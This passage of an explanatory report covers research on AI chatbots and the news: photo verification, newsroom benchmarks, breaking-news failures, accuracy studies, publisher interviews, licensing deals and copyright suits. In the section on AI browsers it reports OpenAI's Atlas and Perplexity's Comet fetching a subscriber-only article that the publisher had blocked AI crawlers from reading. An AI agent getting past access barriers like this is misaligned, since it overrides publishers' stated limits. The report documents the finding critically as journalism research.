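Because all ten photographs were genuine, the test can't show how well the models spot fakes. A program that answered "real" every time would have had a perfect score on that question. Later checks by others cover this. AFP (2025) found that Gemini and Copilot had both accepted as genuine a picture of a protest that Google's own AI had made. In August 2026 Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported that several models still gave false information about fake content circulating online, even after it had published its own fact checks. (AFP also wrote that all seven models in the Tow Center's test had failed to identify the photographs' origins. In fact they had failed to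 do so consistently.)

Jaźwińska and her co-authors did see a use for the models among experts. A model can read blurred signs and recognise vegetation or building styles faster than a person can, which helps when a picture has never appeared online and reverse image search has nothing to match. Foeke Postma of the investigative group Bellingcat told them that he uses the models to interpret details he might otherwise miss. An expert can treat the output as leads and check each one, but other users have no easy way to tell which leads are invented.

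A month later, in Columbia Journalism Review's *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* (2025), Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar argued that AI companies' own tests measure the wrong things for a newsroom. They started from a paper by OpenAI researchers on hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. Many standard tests give credit for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank, so a model scores better by guessing. In the invented example above, such a test would rank the paid tool first, 48 points to 40, despite its 12 extra mistakes.

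The article drew on a workshop at which a Northwestern University team asked 23 journalists what a news benchmark should cover. They named six uses: extracting information, searching by meaning, summarising, converting content from one form to another, background research and fact-checking. The workshop also showed that a shared benchmark is hard to build, because newsrooms work in very different ways and open test data could expose confidential material. Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar suggested that individual newsrooms should meanwhile write "fail tests" for the tasks they care about most.

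Their best evidence for this was GPT-5's mixed results. GPT-5 did better than earlier models at establishing when, where and by whom a photograph was taken, but Bellingcat found it significantly worse than an older ChatGPT model at working out locations. The two tasks sound almost identical, so a general score for "visual reasoning" would have been a poor predictor of performance on either.

### Browsers and breaking news

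Chandrasekar and Jaźwińska tested two AI browsers, OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, for Columbia Journalism Review's *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls* (2025). These browsers can carry out tasks on web pages for their users. Both retrieved the full text of a 9,000-word subscriber-only article from MIT Technology Review. The same companies' ordinary chatbots said they could not access it because the magazine had blocked their crawlers.

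The demonstration used a single article, and its result may not have lasted. According to MediaPost's *Pushing Past The Paywall*, the technology site Gadgets 360 tried the same thing after the article came out, and the browsers denied it access. OpenAI said that by default it did not train its models on what users saw in Atlas, and that it would not train on pages that blocked its scraper, even if a user opted in to the browser's memory feature.

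Atlas seemed to avoid reading pages from publishers that were suing OpenAI, which may be a more lasting concern. When asked to summarise a PCMag article, it pieced together an account from tweets, republished copies and other outlets' coverage. When asked about a New York Times article, it summarised reports on the same subject from four other news organisations, three of which had licensing deals with OpenAI. A publisher that keeps the browser out may therefore send readers to its competitors.

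Hours after American forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, Wired asked several chatbots about it, and ChatGPT replied, without searching the web, that it hadn't happened. Wired called this "expected behavior", since the model's training data ended in September 2024. In Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), Chandrasekar and Jaźwińska disagreed. They put Wired's question to ChatGPT on 5 January, two days after the capture, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so old training data could not be the whole explanation.

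Their explanation is that chatbots search only some of the time. Live searches are slow and expensive, so an automated system decides which questions need one, and it can decide badly. A Perplexity spokesperson told Wired that its own product had made an error for a related reason, because the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and used less computing power on it. The authors concluded that it is a "product defect" when a company advertises live search but the product fails to use it on a plain question about current events.

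Repeating one question once is weak evidence of how often this happens. In the two days between the tests, OpenAI could also have adjusted its system, and much more had been published about the raid. But the argument about responsibility doesn't depend on the frequency. A user can't know in advance that a question will go to the outdated model, and in this case Perplexity's answer suggested that the user had fallen for misinformation.

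### Later tests of news answers

AI companies have since replaced most of the products in the 2025 tests, and newer ones answer questions about the news far more accurately. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots over 14 days in February 2026, using 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on same-day BBC reports in six languages. Four scored above 90 per cent, led by Gemini 3 Flash at 95.6 per cent, while GPT-5 scored 85 per cent. The best systems in 2022 scored roughly 60 per cent on a similar test.

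When the researchers repeated the exercise for a day with and without the five answer options, average accuracy was 86.9 per cent with them and about 71 per cent without. Accuracy was also lower in Hindi, at 79 per cent against 89 to 91 per cent for the other languages, largely because the chatbots used English-language sources that gave different details.

More than 70 per cent of the errors came from failing to find a suitable source. When chatbots found the right source, they almost always extracted the right answer. This partly answers OpenAI's complaint that the test was atypical. The task isolates the step where these systems most often go wrong, even if people rarely paste in an excerpt and ask where it came from.

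Evidence on citation is harder to compare because none of the newer tests repeats the excerpt task. EBU and BBC researchers compared the BBC's results from early 2025 with a second round later that year and found that the share of answers about BBC content with any significant problem had fallen from 51 to 37 per cent. (Techdirt had reported the 51 per cent as the rate of factual errors.) The figure for all the public broadcasters in the second round was 45 per cent. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports serious sourcing problems in 31 per cent of answers and major accuracy problems in 20 per cent.

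By 2026 most chatbot answers came with a link. Suzgun and colleagues told the chatbots to cite their sources, and 85 to 98 per cent of responses did, depending on the chatbot. Chatbots that cited more often were not reliably more accurate. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5 per cent of its answers, while GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet almost never did, even though every question came from a BBC article. The BBC restricts AI crawlers and has threatened legal action over scraping, so a company that respects its wishes will cite it less. A missing citation can therefore be a sign of good conduct, which makes it harder to score these tools on whether they credit the original publisher.

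AI models still struggle with questions that contain a mistake. When Suzgun and colleagues slightly changed a fact in the question, accuracy fell from 88–96 per cent to 19–70 per cent. Chatbots did better in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked six chatbots about false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, and half of the 30 questions assumed the story was true. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. The most likely reason is that fact-checkers had already written about the propaganda, whereas nobody had published corrections of the details that Suzgun and colleagues made up.

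NPR also compared chatbots with ordinary search, which the Tow Center's design did not allow. Chatbots left a false story completely unchallenged less often than a first page of search results did. The AI summaries that now appear above those results did worse than the links below them. Google said its products had performed well but that the queries were "rare" and unrepresentative, much as OpenAI had said in 2024. Microsoft said its answers were grounded in search results and that it encouraged users to check the sources.

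Chatbots still fail often in tests with stricter grading. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a Forum AI study in which nearly 36 per cent of answers about elections contained at least one factual error and 90 per cent failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. These figures do not contradict the 90 per cent accuracy that some of the same companies' chatbots reached on multiple-choice questions, because a long answer has many chances to include an error and the 90 per cent failure rate combines three kinds of failure.

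The Tow Center ran each query only once, a limitation that Full Fact's project *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* addresses. Full Fact staff asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. Many of the answers to the 22 questions they assessed were reliable, but some models presented outdated information as current, and one failed to keep to a coherent answer.

Through 2025, AI assistants became less likely to decline to answer, the behaviour that Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar most wanted to see. According to heise online's *European Broadcasting Union*, the assistants in the broadcasters' study refused only 0.5 per cent of questions. NewsGuard reported in 2025 that chatbots that had declined some of its prompts a year earlier now answered every one, and got 35 per cent wrong.

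## Interviews and records on publishers, readers and AI companies

### The interviews behind *Journalism Zero*

In *Journalism Zero* (2025), Jaźwińska and Pete Brown report on interviews with 34 people in the United States and Europe about relations between news organisations and technology companies. They held the interviews between May and October 2024, just before the first of these product tests. Twenty-four interviewees worked in news, as executives, editors, product managers or AI specialists. Six were former executives of technology platforms, two represented AI companies and two were AI experts. The interviews were semi-structured, with prepared questions and room for follow-up. The researchers promised everyone anonymity, which probably helped people speak frankly about companies they might need to do business with.

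The authors use "Journalism Zero" to mean the point at which journalism loses its ties to its audience. Chatbots could bring that point closer by keeping readers away from publishers' sites. One executive, whose outlet had signed a deal with an AI company, called the risk "disintermediation", meaning that the publisher no longer stands between the journalist and the reader.

Many of the news executives had been let down by technology companies before. One executive told the Tow Center researchers that publishers had built much of their audience on rented property, and then "the landlord evicted us". In 2020, Google promised publishers $1 billion over three years, and Facebook made a similar promise in 2021. Facebook began to pull out in 2022 and blocked news in Canada in 2023 in response to the country's Online News Act.

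The figures on lost traffic in *Journalism Zero* come from other organisations. TollBit, a marketplace where AI firms can pay for publishers' content, found that AI search bots sent 95.7 per cent fewer readers to websites than Google search did. TollBit has a commercial interest in the subject, but separate data from Comscore and Similarweb also showed that chatbots supplied a negligible share of visits to news sites. These figures don't measure how many readers publishers have lost, because some people who ask a chatbot would never have searched for the article. One interviewee, who led AI work at an international broadcaster, thought predictions of a 50 to 80 per cent fall in traffic within a year had no basis in data. Brown and Jaźwińska wrote that by the time the report came out in May 2025, many publishers were seeing sharp declines in visits from search engines.

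Interviewees also worried about credit, under the headings of brand integrity and brand dilution. A chatbot can attach a newspaper's name to a false statement, or use the paper's reporting in a way that makes readers forget who did the work. Fear of false statements also made most of the publishers reluctant to offer their own AI products. An executive at a public broadcaster said an organisation that depends on trust should aim to be the second or third to try such a product, and learn from whoever went first.

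Most interviewees agreed that the early licensing deals set a useful precedent, because an AI company that pays for news concedes that news is worth paying for. They disagreed about nearly everything else about the deals. One called them "a really scary moment for journalism", while another thought they "could be free money". Interviewees repeatedly called for more collaboration among publishers and between publishers and AI companies.

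The most hopeful people in the study worked for technology companies. One platform leader with a background in journalism said each industry needs the other. A representative of an AI company argued that the company couldn't succeed unless publishers did, because its product needs a steady supply of new, verified facts.

This is a good argument for the AI industry as a whole, but a weaker one for any single company. Every chatbot benefits from a healthy press, whether or not its maker helps pay for it, so each company has a reason to let the others pay. The interviewees from AI companies may well have meant what they said. But many technology companies have been shrinking the teams that deal with news organisations, and an editor at a major international outlet said that a publisher without something a company explicitly wants will probably be "ghosted".

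Brown and Jaźwińska used a purposive sample, choosing people for their knowledge and positions, and did not claim that the findings apply more widely. Such interviews can show what arguments people in the industry use and what experiences lie behind them, but not how common each view is. Interviews with two people from AI companies can show that some in the industry make a hopeful case, but not whether it guides any company's decisions. The interviews ended before OpenAI built search into ChatGPT, so much of what people said about generative search was a forecast.

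### A public record of deals and lawsuits

In December 2025, the Tow Center launched its AI Deals and Disputes Tracker, which Jaźwińska introduced in Columbia Journalism Review's *Lawsuit or License?* (2025). The tracker uses publicly available information to record lawsuits, deals and grants between news publishers and AI companies. According to beSpacific's *AI Deals and Disputes Tracker*, the Tow Center updates it at the start of each month and invites readers to tell Jaźwińska about omissions.

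The New York Times is an example of why a simple list of friends and enemies would not work. It sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in 2023, then signed a multi-year licence with Amazon that is reportedly worth $20 million to $25 million a year. These actions are consistent, because by suing, the Times shows AI companies that it will not let them use its work for free, and the Amazon contract is evidence that a buyer exists. The personal website veda.ng puts the Times's legal costs at $28 million, equal to about 13 to 17 months of the reported Amazon payments. Jaźwińska pointed out that the vast majority of publishers can afford neither a lawsuit nor the negotiations for a formal deal, though the results of both will probably affect what they can earn.

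Public records also have limits. In the Amazon example, outsiders know the reported price but not necessarily how the parties arrived at it, or what either can do if the other breaks its promises. Felix Simon of the Reuters Institute, a centre at Oxford University that studies journalism, argued in *We need clarity about the deals between AI companies and news publishers* (2024) that a deal can suit both parties without being good for either industry, or for society. Secrecy makes these wider effects hard to check, and it puts smaller publishers at a disadvantage because they have to negotiate without knowing the going rate.

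A tracker built on public information is likely to miss more deals than lawsuits, because lawsuits normally begin with a public filing, while companies can sign a contract without announcing it.

Even the known deals are hard to count. *Platforms and Publishers* listed 100 confirmed AI deals by February 2025, covering 704 news brands. In September 2026, The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) gave Rob Kelly's tally of 99. Deals can't have stopped completely for 19 months, so the two lists must count different things. One contract can cover a single newspaper or a whole publishing group, and the earlier list noted that Dow Jones's Factiva service had announced agreements covering nearly 4,000 sources.

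Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar updated the tracker's findings on 29 October 2026 in Columbia Journalism Review's *Who wins, who sues, who pays the price*. That month alone had produced the following:

| Type | Development in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Grants | The OpenAI Foundation gave $50 million to 163 American non-profits, including 29 journalistic organisations |
| Lawsuits | USA Today Co. sued OpenAI for more than $250 million; Canadian news organisations sued Anthropic |
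| Deals | Google expanded a pilot licensing programme to more than 400 publications worldwide |
| Collective action | More than 40 organisations joined SPUR, a publishers' coalition on standards for AI use of news |

In this table, far more publications are involved in deals than in lawsuits. The gap is much smaller when counting separate agreements and disputes, because 400 of the publications belong to a single Google programme. USA Today Co. appears on both sides. Before it sued OpenAI, it had licensed its work to Perplexity and agreed to help launch Microsoft's content marketplace. According to Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar, some publishers have even sued a company that had previously given them money.

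The update also reported "striking geographic inequities". Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, made a separate count and found that 71 per cent of AI companies' deals were with Western English-language media, according to a headline in White (2026), *Meta sued over training data behind its AI*. Some of this gap may arise because researchers are more likely to notice announcements in English, but 71 per cent is too large a share for that to be the whole explanation. There are also obvious commercial reasons, since the biggest AI companies are American and American publishers have been among the quickest to sue them. The imbalance could also affect readers. Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots were less accurate in Hindi largely because they relied on English-language sources, and deals that mostly pay for news in English would do little to fix that.

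### Why readers keep asking

*AI Versus Accuracy? We're Willing to Make the Trade-Off*, which Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar published in February 2026, is about people who keep asking AI about the news even though they "know the answers they are getting are not perfect", according to Columbia Journalism Review. This gives publishers little reason to hope that people will give up on chatbots once the errors are well known.

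Using a chatbot for news can be sensible even for people who know it makes mistakes. Someone who is mildly curious about an election abroad may prefer a quick answer that is usually right to ten minutes of reading. But knowing that chatbots make mistakes doesn't help much in judging a particular answer. Answers rarely include any sign of doubt, so users have no good way to decide when the extra reading is worth it. Complaints about accuracy alone are therefore unlikely to bring readers back to publishers.

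### Proposals for controlling AI agents

*AI Agents Are Coming for News* (May 2026), by Chandrasekar and Jaźwińska, considers how publishers can try to control what AI tools do with their work if readers stay with those tools. It discusses programs that gather and summarise news on a user's behalf. More than three-quarters of news executives in a Reuters Institute report expected such programs to have a large or very large impact on publishers. A publisher's main "readership" could then be software, and the publisher would learn very little about the people using it.

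The article's technical proposals came from two speakers at a journalism festival in Perugia, Lucky Gunasekara of Miso.ai and Florent Daudens of Mizal AI. They recommended three tools that anyone can adopt.

| Tool | What a publisher could do with it | What AI companies would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI systems to request outside data | Supply articles directly to agents, and decide in what format and to which ones | Connect their agents to the publisher's feed, and stop scraping the same articles elsewhere |
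| Skill.md, a file of instructions for agents | Ask agents to keep the tone, attribute quotations and include citations | Make their agents read the instructions and follow them |
| Really Simple Licensing, a standard for stating legal terms | Say which uses it allows (training, summaries, citation) and what it charges | Check the terms before using an article, and pay |

Daudens said that publishers who sign a one-off deal with OpenAI learn nothing about demand, unlike those who build on the protocols. Agents' requests could show publishers what people want to know and where reliable information is missing. Both speakers have founded AI companies that might gain if publishers took this advice, though that doesn't make the advice bad.

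Everything in the right-hand column is voluntary. AI companies have some incentive to cooperate, because articles that come straight from the publisher are cleaner than scraped copies and should lead to fewer mistakes. Chandrasekar and Jaźwińska doubted that this would be enough. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Wikipedia had offered a paid feed for years while AI companies scraped its pages for free, and it began to win licensing agreements only after complaining in public. Setting prices has little effect while AI companies can take the same articles for free, so the protocols need to be backed by effective technical barriers or an enforced law.

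Chandrasekar and Jaźwińska recommended regulation and enforcement. Gunasekara similarly said in Perugia that a fair market couldn't exist alongside a black market. Chandrasekar and Jaźwińska also wanted publishers to ask for more than money, since existing deals don't guarantee accurate citation or always provide detailed information about audiences. They cited a survey as evidence of public support for government action. In it, 71 per cent of Canadians wanted their government to stop AI companies from repackaging news without permission or payment. However, an industry group, News Media Canada, commissioned the survey, and a question about taking things without permission invites that answer.

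They were more encouraged by publishers' efforts to work together, which many of the people interviewed in 2024 had called for. SPUR (Standards for Publisher Usage Rights) began in Britain and admitted its first foreign member, the Belgian company Mediahuis, in May 2026. Five months later its new members included the New York Times, the news agency AFP and The Economist (Stanciuc, 2026, *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*). The coalition wants common standards for licensing deals (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*). In *Lawsuit or License?*, Jaźwińska relayed a concern from Kari McMahon of A Media Operator that publishers that rush to sign their own contracts make it harder for the industry to agree on terms. Common standards could help with this problem.

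### Copyright, fair use and payment

Publishers argue in court that AI companies copied their work without permission and now use it to compete with them. Nine regional American newspapers sued OpenAI and Microsoft in November 2025 for more than $10 billion, saying the companies had taken traffic, advertising and subscriptions from them. The training data did include news. The Times found that its articles made up 1.2 per cent of a reconstruction of the data used to train GPT-2, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

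In the United States, AI companies mostly reply that training is fair use. Fair use allows some copying without permission, and courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, how much was copied and the effect on the original's market. Supporters see learning patterns from millions of documents as a new use that doesn't replace any one of them. Authors Alliance, a non-profit that represents authors, also wrote that it "strongly" believes training is fair use and expected the courts to agree. Google and OpenAI have lobbied the American government to protect a right to train on publicly available data.

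The companies also argue that AI tools help people find journalism, as OpenAI did in its replies to the Tow Center's tests. This could be true of a small outlet that few people would otherwise come across, but the traffic figures so far are evidence against it for publishers as a whole.

The fair use argument is stronger for training than for live answers drawn from today's articles, because live answers can replace a visit to the publisher's site, a kind of market harm that courts consider. Linford (2026), in *AI copyright shifts to live answers as Brazil halts Meta*, reported that an adviser to the European Union's top court considered training on press articles lawful but thought that AI companies could owe publishers for live answers. The opinion does not bind the court. Linford also reported that a judge in São Paulo ordered Meta to stop training its AI on Brazilian news, so there is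 no international agreement even about training.

American courts have not settled whether training AI on journalism is fair use. As of August 2026, the Times case had produced no ruling on the question, according to veda.ng. The two sides had been fighting over evidence, including a sample of 20 million ChatGPT logs. In July the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI, alleging that for two years it had hidden its ability to search its training data and logs. Benesch's *AI Reporter August 2026* (2026) also lists the request. Plaintiffs filed eight new AI copyright lawsuits in November 2026, according to Harfield's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, a monthly summary from the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright holders.

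Payment seems to be moving in the same direction as the European opinion. Kelly told The Media Copilot that training was fading from licensing deals. Pachal (2026) observed in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* that the large agreements of recent years seemed to be slowing down, while AI companies were starting to pay when a publisher's content appeared in an answer. Perplexity and Microsoft had both announced such schemes by the end of 2025. Perplexity set aside $42.5 million for publishers, to be shared according to how often users of its Comet browser read their work, how often it appears in search results there, and how often Comet's agent uses it.

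The fairness of paying publishers by use depends on measuring that use correctly. If a company paid only the publishers its chatbot cited, it would pay the wrong publisher whenever the chatbot misattributed an article, and the March 2025 test found many such errors. The AI company also usually holds the records, so a publisher would have to trust its count or win the right to inspect it. Pachal raises a different objection, that the older material behind the answers also deserves a fee.

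Some of the lawsuits will end in contracts. The Brazilian newspaper Folha de S.Paulo settled its lawsuit against OpenAI in return for a commercial deal, according to *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026). Kelly thinks OpenAI may settle with the Times too. A settlement might be good for the Times, but it would leave the fair use question unanswered, and publishers that can't afford to sue would still not know whether AI companies have to pay them.
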